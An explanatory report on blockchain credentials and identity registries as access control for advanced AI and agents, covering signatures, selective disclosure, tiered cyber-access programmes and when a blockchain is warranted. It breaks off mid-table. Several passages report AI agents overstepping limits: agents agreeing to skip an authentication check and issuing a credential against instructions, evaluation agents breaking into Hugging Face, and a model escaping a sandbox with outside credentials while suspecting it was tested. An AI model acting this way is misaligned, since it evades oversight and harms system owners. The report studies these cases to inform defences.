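# Blockchain-based credentials and identity registries as access control for advanced AI systems

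## What credentials, registries and blockchains do in an access request

Access control is the set of rules and mechanisms that determine who may use a computer system and for what purposes. Providers of advanced AI models need it because some of the models' abilities can be used for good or harm. For example, a model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. Online services now also need to control access by AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions for someone else, such as placing an order or calling another program. Some engineers and researchers propose using blockchains, which are records that many computers hold in identical copies and add to by agreement, to help decide who may use powerful AI and which AI agents may use other services.

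The parts are easiest to follow in a single invented request. Ruth is a security researcher who looks for weaknesses in software for a firm called Calder Security. She wants to use a model that an AI provider withholds from the general public because it is good at breaking into systems. The provider has never met Ruth. Some AI companies already run their own identity checks on such customers, but in this case Calder checked her background when it hired her and is willing to confirm that in writing. Calder's statement then has to reach the provider in a form that outsiders cannot forge, alter or use as their own.

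### Keys, signatures and hashes

A key pair is two long numbers, a private key and a public key, that software generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and may give the public key to anyone. The owner uses the private key to compute a digital signature on a message, which anyone can check with the public key. Nobody can feasibly compute the private key from the public key. In symbols, s = Sign(private key, message), and Verify(public key, message, s) returns true only if the matching private key produced s for exactly that message.

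Signing software usually works on a hash of the document, a short fingerprint of fixed length (64 hexadecimal digits with the common function SHA-256). Changing one character of the document changes the hash completely. *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.1* (Alkhraishi, Andrieu et al., 2026) describes a three-step routine for credentials. Software first puts the text into a standard form by removing spaces and line breaks and fixing the order of the fields, then hashes the result, and finally signs the hash. Whoever checks the signature repeats the first two steps and tests the signature against the new hash. Without the standard form, two programs could write the same facts with different spacing and disagree about whether the signature was valid.

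Blockchains use the same tools. The participating computers gather new entries into blocks, and each block contains the hash of the block before it. Altering an old entry would break every later link, and the other computers would reject the altered copy. Anyone may take part in a public blockchain such as Bitcoin or Ethereum, while a permissioned blockchain admits only chosen members, such as a group of AI companies and auditors.

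Many blockchains also run smart contracts, which are programs stored on the chain that the participating computers execute. A smart contract could hold a list of approved employers and accept a change only when three of five named organisations have signed it. It could also check whether Ruth meets the conditions for access. But it cannot start or stop a model in the provider's data centre. The provider's servers do that, so they are the enforcement point, where a request succeeds or fails.

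### Credentials, identifiers and registries

A digital credential is a signed statement about a person, organisation or agent that others can check. The most widely cited format comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards. Its specification, *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025), describes three main roles: the issuer makes and signs the statement (Calder), the holder keeps and presents it (Ruth), and the verifier checks it (the AI provider). Ruth keeps the credential herself, so she can use it even when Calder's computers are switched off. By contrast, when someone logs in to one website with an account from another, the company behind the account takes part in every login.

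All three parties may need to consult a registry, the shared record of identifiers, public keys and credential status. Sporny and colleagues say a registry can be a trusted database, a government ID database or a distributed ledger (the broader family that includes blockchains), and that one system often uses several.

Calder needs a name in that registry. One option is a decentralized identifier, or DID, a three-part line of text such as "did:example:calder". The first part marks it as a DID, the middle part names the method for looking it up, and the last part identifies Calder within that method. Looking up the DID returns a small file, the DID document, which lists Calder's public keys. Whoever controls the DID can change the file, for example to replace an old key. Version 1.0 of the DID format became an official web standard in July 2022 (W3C, 2022).

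A decentralized identifier (DID) does not need a blockchain, although the word "decentralized" leads many readers to think it does. *Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.1* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2026), the draft of the specification's next version, requires no particular underlying technology and counts databases of any kind as possible registries. Many DID methods use a distributed ledger, but some do not. Blockchains are still the usual choice, which *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) attributes to their permanent records and lack of a central operator.

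A DID by itself carries very little information about its owner. Anyone can generate any number of them without permission. If a stranger creates "did:example:calder-security" and enters a key for it, the registry will return that key just as it returns the real firm's. The provider therefore has to learn from another source which identifier belongs to the Calder it has decided to trust.

### One access request, step by step

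Calder first creates its DID and enters its public key in the registry. It needs to do this only once, but must update the registry if it later changes its key. Ruth installs a wallet, which is a program that stores keys and credentials, and the wallet generates a key pair for her. She sends Calder the public key and signs a test message to show that she holds the private one. Calder then writes a credential containing her name, her role as a vulnerability researcher, confirmation that she passed the firm's vetting, a one-year validity period, and her public key. It signs the credential and sends it to her.

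The public key in the credential ties the statement to Ruth. Alkhraishi and colleagues compare this kind of link to the photograph on a driving licence, which a police officer checks against the driver's face. Calder could instead put a DID for Ruth in the credential, and the provider would fetch her key from the registry. This requires an extra lookup but lets Ruth replace her key without asking Calder for a new credential.

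The credential goes into the wallet and stays off the blockchain, where other participants could read her details and nobody could easily erase them.

Some weeks later Ruth asks the provider for access to the restricted model. The provider's server replies with a list of the facts it requires and a challenge, which is a new random number that it will accept only once. Her wallet assembles a presentation containing the credential, the random number and the provider's name, and signs it with her private key. The random number prevents replay, because someone who recorded the exchange and sent it again would face a new number that the old signature doesn't cover. The provider's name guards against a fake site that passes the real provider's challenge to Ruth and tries to pass her answer back. Her wallet would sign a presentation containing the fake site's name, so the real provider would reject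 it. A designer has to add these protections deliberately because, as Sporny and colleagues warn, the data format alone does not prevent replay or interception.

The provider's software then takes Calder's DID from the credential, fetches the DID document and checks Calder's signature with the key it finds there. Next, it checks Ruth's signature on the presentation with the key inside the credential. According to PPC Land's *W3C sets September 3 deadline for feedback on DID Resolution v1* (2026), the W3C published common rules for looking up DID documents in August 2026 as a candidate standard, which needs two independent implementations of every feature before it can become final.

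A genuine credential can be out of date. Ruth may have left Calder in March, nine months before her credential expires, so the provider also checks the status information Calder publishes to see whether Calder has withdrawn the credential. A separate status page for each credential would be a poor design, because every visit could show Calder which service Ruth was using.

So far the provider has established who is asking (authentication). It must still decide what that party may do (authorisation). Sporny and colleagues say the format in their credential standard is unsuitable for authorisation unless it is used with a separate authorisation framework, and they leave open how a verifier chooses which issuers to trust. The provider therefore needs its own rules. For example, it might accept vetting statements from the forty employers on its list, require a security role, allow 200 requests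 a day to the restricted model, and keep logs. Calder is on the list and Ruth's role qualifies, so the provider's server opens the session.

| Step | Contact with the registry | What could do the job without a blockchain |
|---|---|---|
| Calder publishes its public key | Writes, once and at each key change | A file on Calder's website, or an industry body's database |
| Calder issues the credential | None | Ordinary software at Calder |
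| Ruth's wallet stores it | None | Her phone or computer |
| The provider sends a random number | None | The provider's server |
| Ruth's wallet signs | None | Her phone or computer |
| The provider looks up Calder's key | Reads, or uses a recent saved copy | The same file or database |
| The provider checks the status | Reads, or uses a recent saved copy | A signed list on a web server |
| The provider decides | None, unless the registry also holds the list of approved employers | The provider's own list |

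Three of the eight steps always involve the registry, and an ordinary server could handle each of them without Ruth noticing a difference. The Agent Network Protocol, a scheme for identifying AI agents, keeps its DIDs on centrally managed web servers. The case for a blockchain therefore depends on who could tamper with the record or take it offline, and on whether the parties can agree on someone to run the server.

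AI agents can follow much the same sequence. Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*, built a prototype at the Technical University of Berlin with two organisations, each running two agents on OpenAI's language models. In each organisation, one agent issued credentials to the other. Agents from different organisations then checked each other's credentials, taking turns as holder and verifier. A test ledger operated by the Province of British Columbia stored the public keys, while the agents kept the credentials in their wallets. Ledger lookups and cryptographic code together took less than 1% of the total time.

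That figure is encouraging if the worry is that a registry will slow every request, but the comparison favored the registry. The language models handled every message and credential one at a time, which made the total time very long. The experiment also ran on a single computer, so it doesn't show how a ledger would perform with millions of agents.

The failures are more instructive. The researchers had the language models run the whole procedure, using written instructions and a set of cryptographic tools. Agents forgot data they had already received, or waited for messages that were not coming. Some dropped or misspelt a field in a credential, so the signature no longer matched. In one run, an agent failed to authenticate itself, the two agents agreed that one-way authentication was enough, and the issuer gave out the credential against its instructions. The success rates are out of date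 because the models, from the GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o families, are far behind those of late 2026. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues plan to have ordinary program code route the credentials and leave the model to make judgements, such as whether to share a credential. That remedy is still relevant, because two agents cannot agree to skip a check that fixed code always runs.

### Proving a fact without giving a name

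The provider needs to know that an employer it trusts has vetted Ruth. It may not need her name, and she may not want her name in a file next to the attack techniques she has been studying. Selective disclosure lets a holder reveal some facts in a credential and withhold the rest.

A common way to reveal only some of the facts in a credential uses just hashes and a signature. When Calder writes the credential, it pairs each fact with a random string and hashes the pair, so the entry for Ruth's name is h = H(random string, "name", "Ruth"). Calder then signs the list of hashes. To show that Ruth passed vetting, her wallet sends the signed list, the fact "vetted: yes" in plain text, and the random string for that fact. The provider hashes the fact with its random string, finds the result in the list and checks Calder's signature. The list also contains the hash of Ruth's name, but the provider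 can't work out the name from it without the random string. If Calder had left out the random strings, the provider could have hashed every name on Calder's staff page until one matched.

This method is a published internet standard called SD-JWT, and Alkhraishi and colleagues list it among the accepted ways of securing a credential. It hides her name, but the provider still sees that Calder signed. The provider also sees the same list of hashes, signature and public key at every visit, so it can link her visits, and two services that compared their records could tell they were dealing with the same person.

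A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, closes most of that gap. Ruth's statement would be: "I hold an unexpired credential, signed by one of the employers on your approved list, that records a successful vetting, and I control the key it names." Her wallet computes the proof from the credential and her private key, and sends only the proof. The provider's software then runs a test that a false statement has practically no chance of passing. The provider learns that an approved employer vetted this person, but cannot tell which employer, which credential or which key. The wallet includes the provider's random number in the calculation, so an eavesdropper cannot reuse the proof. It also computes a new proof each time, so two visits look unrelated.

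Part of this is close to standard practice. A signature scheme called BBS lets an issuer sign a set of facts once and lets the holder derive new proofs that reveal only some of them. In an example from Sporny and colleagues, a residence card holds ten personal details, including a photograph, a birth date and a card number, and the holder reveals only the country of birth. The proof still shows who issued the card. To hide Calder among forty employers, Ruth would also need to prove that her issuer belongs to an approved set. Sporny and colleagues mention this possibility but don't work it out. As of August 2026, the W3C's rules for using BBS were technically complete but not final, because the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, had not finished the scheme itself. A designer who wants settled standards can therefore hide a user's name now,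 but will have to wait longer to prevent the user's visits from being linked.

Calder has to cooperate in any case, because Ruth can withhold facts only if her employer signed them in a format that allows it. Splitting the facts across separate credentials looks simpler, but it can let the holder combine them to make a false claim. Sporny and colleagues describe someone who is a staff member in a university's computing department and a postgraduate student in its economics department. If the university issues a separate credential for each role and each department, that person can present "staff member" with "Department of Economics", and both signatures will be valid.

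The cryptography also cannot hide information that leaks by other routes. A payment card or network address may identify Ruth, and if Calder employs only one vulnerability researcher, her employer and role together identify her. A provider that cannot tell whether two visits come from the same person also cannot hold Ruth to 200 requests a day or block her after misuse, unless the design includes another mechanism for doing so.

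### What a valid check establishes

When every signature passes in the ordinary version of the request, the provider knows that whoever answered the challenge controls the private key matching the credential. It also knows that Calder's key signed the statement, that the statement has not changed since, and that Calder had not withdrawn it at the last status check. Sporny and colleagues state that verifying a credential does not make its contents true.

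A signature proves control of a key but doesn't identify who used it. If Ruth lent her laptop to a colleague, or a thief copied her wallet, their signatures would look the same as hers.

Calder may have done a careless background check, or it may be a shell company that sells vetting statements. A blockchain would preserve a false statement as reliably as a true one. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues distinguish trust in the ledger's operation from trust in the organisations that issue credentials. They leave unresolved how to identify trustworthy issuers and under what law others could rely on them. They suggest adapting the European Union's eIDAS regulation, which already provides for supervised lists of trusted issuers but was designed for people and companies. Someone would still have to decide whether Calder belongs on such a list, because a valid signature doesn't show that an issuer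 is trustworthy.

The credential also doesn't show what Ruth intends to do. Vetting covers her past, and a researcher with a clean record can still use the model to help rob a bank.

Identity is a weaker guide to conduct for AI agents than for people. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, point out that the same model can respond differently to the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. An operator can also run many copies of an agent at once, and unless the key is tied to one piece of hardware, every copy can answer the same challenge. Ramil and colleagues add that an operator could register a valid DID, build up a good reputation and then quietly swap in a different model behind the same key. Xu and Liu (2026), in *AgentDID*, add a check at the time of the interaction on whether the agent's context and capabilities are still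 valid. This could catch an agent that has changed since it enrolled, but an unchanged agent whose owner has just given it a harmful task would still pass.

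## Deciding what to restrict and who enforces the restriction

In Ruth's request, the registry supplied Calder's public key and the status of her credential, and the provider's server handled everything else. Every design in this field divides the work this way. A registry records who has permission, but a server, chip or smart contract has to check it and block anyone without permission. A designer therefore has to start with what is to be restricted and find where someone can withhold it.

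### Four kinds of access

The phrase "access to AI" covers at least four things, and a different party is able to refuse each one.

The most familiar case is a hosted model. Its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, stay in the provider's data centre, while customers send requests and receive answers. The provider enforces restrictions on its own servers, where it can refuse an account, cap its use or reject particular kinds of request. It can therefore limit what customers do without denying them all access. In November 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 is on general release, but its classifiers (programs that flag risky requests) block high-risk security work, and an older model answers instead.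 Organisations that Anthropic has approved can use Claude Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards. Business customers without that approval can still use Mythos inside a product that scans code for flaws, and the product limits what they can use it for.

When an AI agent uses outside services, each service has to enforce the restriction itself. For example, an agent that books flights works through the airline's servers, and only the airline can make those servers refuse an agent with no identifiable principal. A registry of agents is therefore more useful the more services consult it.

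A third group wants computing power to train models from scratch, which takes thousands of chips but no permission from an AI provider. If the customer rents the chips, the cloud company can decline the contract or switch off the machines. If the customer wants to buy them, the seller can refuse, but after a sale only a control built into the chips could restrict their use.

A website that hosts a model's weights can require a credential before someone downloads them, but it cannot check again when that person uses the copy.

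| What someone wants | Where a refusal takes effect | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|
| A hosted model | The provider's servers | A stolen account, or a similar model elsewhere |
| An outside service, through an agent | The service's own servers | A flaw in the service's software, or a stolen key |
| Large amounts of computing power | The cloud company's contracts and machines, possibly the chips | Splitting the order among several companies |
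| A copy of model weights | The download server, once | A second copy from anyone who has the first |

### What a registry entry can stop

Suppose Calder withdraws Ruth's credential. With a hosted model, the provider's server reads the new status from the registry and blocks her next session. This works because the provider owns the server and has chosen to check the registry. If the provider ignored the registry for a valuable customer, no blockchain entry could stop its server from answering, and the other members could only expel the provider or sue.

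When a provider enforces its rules, the approval level recorded for an account can greatly affect what the user can do with a model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic ran one model, Claude Opus 5.5, on ten multistage hacking challenges, five times each, and varied only the safeguards that go with each approval level. For an account without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. At the lowest approved level, they blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. At the next level, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. The test was small, and Anthropic was examining its own safeguards.

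A developer that hosts a model can monitor use, limit request rates, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and retire the model (Toh and Jain, 2026, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*). If the weights are freely downloadable, the developer has none of these powers over the downloaded copies. Safeguards trained into the model don't restore this control, because anyone who downloads it can train them out. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Even if a registry correctly showed that a user's licence had ended, the user's copy could keep running.

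A registry can still matter when a downloaded copy of a model uses outside platforms. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, observes that further training removes the controls inside a model, but controls on outside platforms can survive. For example, an agent running on downloaded weights still has to log in to an airline's website.

Secure hardware could let a developer restrict who runs a model even after its weights have been downloaded. The developer would publish encrypted weights and keep the decryption key. The customer's chip would hold a private key from the manufacturer in a sealed area that the customer cannot read. To start the model, the chip would sign a statement identifying itself and the software it is running. A key server would check that statement, look up the customer's permission in the registry, and send the decryption key in a form that only that chip could open.

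In this design, the chip and the key server enforce the restriction. A blockchain could hold the list of permitted customers, but it should not hold a readable decryption key, because any participant could copy it. A chip that checked the registry only at start-up could run for months after the customer lost permission, so it would have to check again at intervals and stop if it received no reply. The customer also controls the chip's network connection and could send it an old reply, so the chip would need the same random-number protection that the provider used with Ruth.

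In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) include two related ideas in a plan for halting dangerous training runs: model locking, which restricts deployment through hardware, and offline licensing, under which a chip works only while it has a valid licence. They acknowledge that not all of their mechanisms are ready, particularly those that require hardware changes. The protection is also brittle, because if one customer extracts the readable weights from one chip, everyone else can copy them.

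A blockchain can enforce restrictions by itself only on assets held on the chain. For example, Calder could put $5,000 of digital currency into a smart contract that lets its purchasing agent pay only six listed suppliers. If the agent tries to pay a seventh, the computers that maintain the chain run the contract and reject the payment. The same system stores the permission and enforces it, so Calder doesn't depend on an outside server. The chain can't enforce access to resources outside it. A smart contract can control who owns a token for 1,000 hours on a restricted model, but the hours come from the provider's data centre, and the provider can refuse to honour the token.

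### The case for checking who the customer is

Researchers use the term differential access for giving defenders more powerful AI than the general public gets, or giving it to them earlier. Their argument concerns models whose abilities are equally useful for attack and defence. If a company withholds such a model from everyone, determined attackers may still obtain something similar by using open models, stealing weights or building their own, and defenders will have to face them without it. If the company releases the model to everyone, attackers benefit immediately. A middle course is to promote weaker models widely, check the users of stronger ones, and limit the most dangerous to a few users.

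Choosing which few organizations get access to a powerful AI tool is difficult. A hospital or water company may badly need the help but lack the staff to keep the tool secure, while a large security firm can keep it secure but may already be well defended.

There is good evidence that defenders benefit from restricted access. Between April and July 2026, partners in Anthropic's restricted programme, Project Glasswing, used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems, as Help Net Security reported. The argument for restriction also requires that attackers lack the same abilities long enough for defenders to make repairs, and that period can be short. In November 2026 OpenAI confined its strongest security model to vetted teams, then began selling models with comparable abilities to the general public two weeks later, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks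 Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs*. A registry that takes a year to build will have to serve successive models, since the restriction that prompted it may have ended by the time it opens.

A similar argument applies to people who rent computing power. Ansari describes Egan and Heim's proposal that the US government require computing providers to run "know your customer" checks on developers of advanced AI, much as banks check customers to prevent money laundering. Heim and colleagues extend the idea by proposing that cloud companies secure the systems, keep records, verify what customers report and enforce the rules.

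These checks suit large training runs. A customer who wants 10,000 chips for three months is easy to notice and will sign a contract, and spending a week finding out who owns the company adds little to the cost. Requests to a finished model are harder to check, as Ansari points out, because they are small, arrive in huge numbers and often come from other programs. Monitoring each one also intrudes more on privacy than monitoring a training run. Reusable credentials could help with the volume of requests, because one organisation could spend the week on the check and software could then test the resulting credential whenever the customer opened a session.

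Al Ramiah and colleagues would add a global registry of chips and checks on where the chips go after sale. They compare their scheme to taxation, in which the law sets the rates, employers withhold the money and auditors look for cheating. The registry would make large purchases traceable, which mostly helps with auditing. Blocking a training run would require refusing a sale or licence, or building a limit into the hardware. A determined government would be even harder to restrain. Ansari assessed twenty mechanisms for controlling models after training and rated none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

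### How companies restrict access in 2026

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 and expanded it in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) justifies the programme on the grounds that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model.

By May the programme had three levels, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates with a published software flaw. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refused to write code that exploits the flaw. The version for vetted defenders wrote the code but refused to run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is for specialised work such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), carried out the attack on a test service. OpenAI had trained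 GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable.

Individuals who want trusted access must pass a government ID check through Persona, an identity-verification company. OpenAI also considers other signals, such as the state of the person's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since September 1, 2026, individual members have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, a login secret stored in a physical device. Those without one revert to standard access. Under the rules OpenAI set out in May, organisations could instead attest that their login systems resist phishing. Organisations also sign a contract under which OpenAI approves specific organisation IDs, user IDs and API keys (the codes that programs use to log in), forbids sharing them with outsiders, and can suspend access at its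 sole discretion.

Anthropic started with a much shorter list. In April 2026 only about 40 organisations were getting its Mythos Preview model, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) puts the starting number at about 50, with another 150 joining in June. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers in October:

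- Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis. Individual researchers can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer within days.
- Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing. Reviews can take weeks, and individual researchers cannot apply.
- Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government.

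Calder could therefore apply for the second tier, but Ruth could not do so on her own.

Anthropic also uses Persona for identity checks in some parts of its service. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires an original, physical government document and sometimes a live selfie. It rules out scans, mobile driving licences and employee badges. Ruth's credential from Calder would fail that check both because it is digital and because her employer issued it. Persona holds the images for as long as Anthropic decides. A wallet credential could replace this procedure only if an issuer inspected the physical document and Anthropic agreed to rely on that inspection.

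The US government has also decided who may use certain models. In June 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers whom the Trump administration had approved, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). OpenAI called this a temporary step and objected to making it the long-term default. Earlier that month, Anthropic had taken Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after their release to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, said almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the action against Anthropic.

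The episode also matters for registry design, because the fact that determined a customer's access changed within days from profession to nationality. Ruth's credential records her role and vetting but not her citizenship. A registry therefore has to accept new issuers and new kinds of credential without being rebuilt.

No blockchain appears in the two companies' published rules or in the reporting on the government's approvals. The current arrangements rely on identity documents, account databases, contracts and logs. A shared registry could let Ruth pass a single check and show the result to both companies, which the current arrangements do not offer.

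A shared registry would do less to change who holds the power to choose, because each company would still decide which issuers to accept. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new centre of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. Toh and Jain want public bodies to set the tiers instead. That would require a new law or an agreement among the companies, whatever technology stored the result.

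### A vetted user with bad intent, and an agent that never asks

Ruth could pass every check with a genuine passport, her own passkey and a current credential, and then attack one of Calder's clients. OpenAI tells applicants that it doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

The remaining defences deal with what Ruth does. OpenAI's safeguards still block credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems, even for vetted users. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reported that for GPT-6 Cyber, the restricted model of November 2026, OpenAI added checks on whether the model's behaviour matches the user's authorisation and, by default, accepts API requests only from approved networks. To monitor behaviour, the provider must see the work. Anthropic's programme generally requires customers to let it retain their data,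 and OpenAI warns that it may limit access for customers who insist on zero data retention. A zero-knowledge proof could hide Ruth's name from the provider, but the provider could still inspect her prompts.

A registry could narrow the gap between identity and intent if it also covered permission to test a particular target. OpenAI says wider access depends on greater confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. Calder's statement about Ruth addresses only the first. A bank could sign a second credential that allows Calder to test eleven named servers from March 3 to March 14, and the provider's software could compare the model's commands with that list. Ruth could not sign on the bank's behalf. This would work for penetration tests but not for much of vulnerability research, in which she studies a program on her own computer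 and there is no target owner to ask. A flaw she finds that way may be usable against everyone who runs the program.

An agent can also gain access without requesting it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to an August investigation by the independent evaluator METR. A credential check protects only the access points that use it. The useful measures against an agent that exploits a flaw elsewhere are repairing the flaw, isolating the computer the agent runs on and limiting its network connections.

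The agent may also find a valid key that belongs to someone else, and a registry would still confirm that the key is valid. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed test environment, and the model could solve most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Because the scenarios invited escape, these rates are weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary work. Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion that it was being evaluated more often than earlier Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour outside evaluations harder to predict.

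### Requirements for any registry

Whatever technology it uses, a registry needs answers to four questions. These are possible answers for Ruth's request.

- Who reads it? The AI providers' servers do so whenever a customer opens a session, and auditors may do so occasionally. Reads will far outnumber writes, so the providers will want to keep saved copies.
- Who writes to it? Each employer changes its own keys and the status of its own credentials. Someone else has to decide which employers belong on the approved list, and the rules should name that party and provide for appeals.
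- How fast must a change take effect? The delay includes the age of the provider's saved copy. If that copy can be six hours old, a withdrawal that reaches the registry in five seconds may still take six hours to stop anyone. A model that can complete an attack in one hour needs a much shorter limit.
- How private must it be? Calder's public key can be open to all. Ruth's name and vetting result should stay in her wallet, because a public list of people with access to hacking tools would show thieves whose accounts to steal. Calder should also be unable to see which providers she visits.

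## Deciding whether the registry needs a blockchain

An ordinary database could meet all four requirements if the providers agreed on who should run it. People who favour a blockchain doubt that the providers would agree. Some have argued this since at least 2019, and over the years they have proposed a smaller role for the blockchain.

### From licences for AGI to identities for agents

*Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (Carlson, 2019) proposes eleven "axioms" to stop artificial general intelligence (AI that can match or exceed people at most tasks) from harming humanity. The first would give people access to the technology only under a market licence. Others would put ID codes on all critical hardware and software, check identities through a distributed ledger, keep a lasting record of which components ran, and use petitions on the ledger to help cut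 offenders off from society's resources ("social ostracism"). Carlson wanted smart contracts to apply the rules because a self-improving AI might change faster than people could react.

The licence is the closest precursor to today's access-control proposals, but Carlson does not list it among the eight axioms based on ledgers. A licensing office with a database could issue it. Carlson also overstates the security of ledgers by crediting them with "non-hackability". Old entries are hard to alter, but someone with a stolen key can add new ones, and smart contracts can contain flaws. Carlson matches each danger to the axioms meant to prevent it but does not test them, and concedes that some dangers have no solution.

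By 2023 researchers at Australia's national science agency and the University of New South Wales had turned the general idea into a software architecture. *Decentralised Governance-Driven Architecture for Designing Foundation Model Based Systems* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a permissioned blockchain that surrounds a system built on a large AI model. Each party's public key serves as its identity on the chain, and smart contracts apply rules such as letting only system providers and auditors see the training data. Joining may require a real-world identity check, so someone still has to check documents. The system providers also set up the network, so it does little to reassure a customer who distrusts them.

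Current advocates focus on agents. *Who verifies the verifier?* (Singal, 2026) describes how Indicio, an identity-technology company, promotes decentralised identity and verifiable credentials as a way to delegate authority to agents. Ledger, which makes hardware wallets for cryptocurrency, published a proposal for "registered AI entities" in September 2026. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), a person would approve an agent's spending limit, expiry date and other permissions on a signing device, and a partly blockchain-based system would record the agent's actions. Some Ethereum developers have proposed ERC-8004, a standard for listing agents on the blockchain.

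*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) found that decentralised governance and infrastructure had yet to catch on in the mainstream AI community. The survey comes largely from IC3, a blockchain research initiative with industry funding, so this finding is unlikely to reflect hostility to the technology.

### Five premises

A blockchain is worth its extra cost in an access registry if five things are true:

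1. Several organisations must be able to change the record.
2. They cannot agree on anyone to run it for them.
3. The record may be public and permanent.
4. Reads and writes are fast enough.
5. The chain will outlast the credentials that depend on it.

The flow chart in *Do you need a Blockchain?* (Wüst and Gervais, 2017) is a good way to test the first two. It rules out a blockchain if the application doesn't need to store data, has only one writer, or can use a trusted third party that is always online. Otherwise, the choice depends on the writers. If they are not all known, a public blockchain is suitable. If they are all known and trust one another, they can share an ordinary database. If they are all known but don't trust one another, a permissioned blockchain makes sense, and its members can let outsiders read it if the public needs to check it.

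The answers depend on what counts as a writer. Wüst and Gervais define a writer as a party that takes part in accepting additions to the record, and they class someone who only submits changes as a reader. If forty employers send their key changes to a single AI provider, the provider is still the only writer. In many proposals that cite "multiple stakeholders", the stakeholders only submit changes.

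A claim that the registry's members distrust one another also needs evidence. When Wüst and Gervais asked Skuchain, a company selling a blockchain for supply chains, it acknowledged that a single source of truth would be enough for most features. A permissioned blockchain also leaves some central power in place, because someone decides who may join. A reader can judge a proposal by asking who can expel a member and who can replace the software. If one company can do both, the other members only hold copies of a database that company controls.

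Gerard (2018), in *Do you need a Blockchain?*, calls the flow chart mostly plausible but too optimistic about blockchains. One weakness is that the chart omits records that one party keeps and everyone else can audit, which are often a blockchain's closest competitor.

Whether a blockchain is fast enough depends on how much people write to the registry. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) objects that decentralised ledgers such as Bitcoin are often slow. Wüst and Gervais put Bitcoin's capacity in 2017 at about seven transactions a second, while Visa could handle peaks of more than 50,000. If forty employers each changed a key once a year, even Bitcoin could handle the 40 writes, but registering a billion agents at seven a second would take about four and a half years. Reading is rarely the bottleneck in either case, because a provider can check signatures against a saved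 copy.

### Five ways to keep the record

The web already has a registry that links names to public keys. A certificate authority checks who controls a website's name and signs a certificate containing the site's key. Browsers come with a list of trusted authorities, any of which can normally sign for any site. In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued false certificates for Google and others, and for weeks the affected companies had no way to see them.

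Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which authorities record the certificates they issue. A log operator hashes each entry, repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, called the root, and then signs the root. To prove that Calder's key is among 1,048,576 entries, the operator needs to send only 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. At 32 bytes each, that is 640 bytes. Another short proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

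A dishonest operator could still show one log to Calder and a different one to the AI provider. Independent monitors therefore compare the signed roots they receive, and inconsistent roots prove that the operator cheated. Logs make false entries visible but don't prevent them. If someone recorded a false key under Calder's name, Calder could spot it and complain, but by then the impostor might have used the key for several minutes. A blockchain would have the same problem if the impostor had stolen the key that authorises changes.

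| Option | Time to confirm a write | Cost of a write | Privacy | Tamper evidence | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One provider's database | Milliseconds | Almost nothing | The provider sees everything and controls what others see | None for outsiders, unless the provider publishes signed copies | The provider |
| Certificate authorities | Seconds to minutes if automated | Free from some authorities | Anyone who receives a certificate can read it | Weak without a public log | The authorities, and the software makers that choose which to trust |
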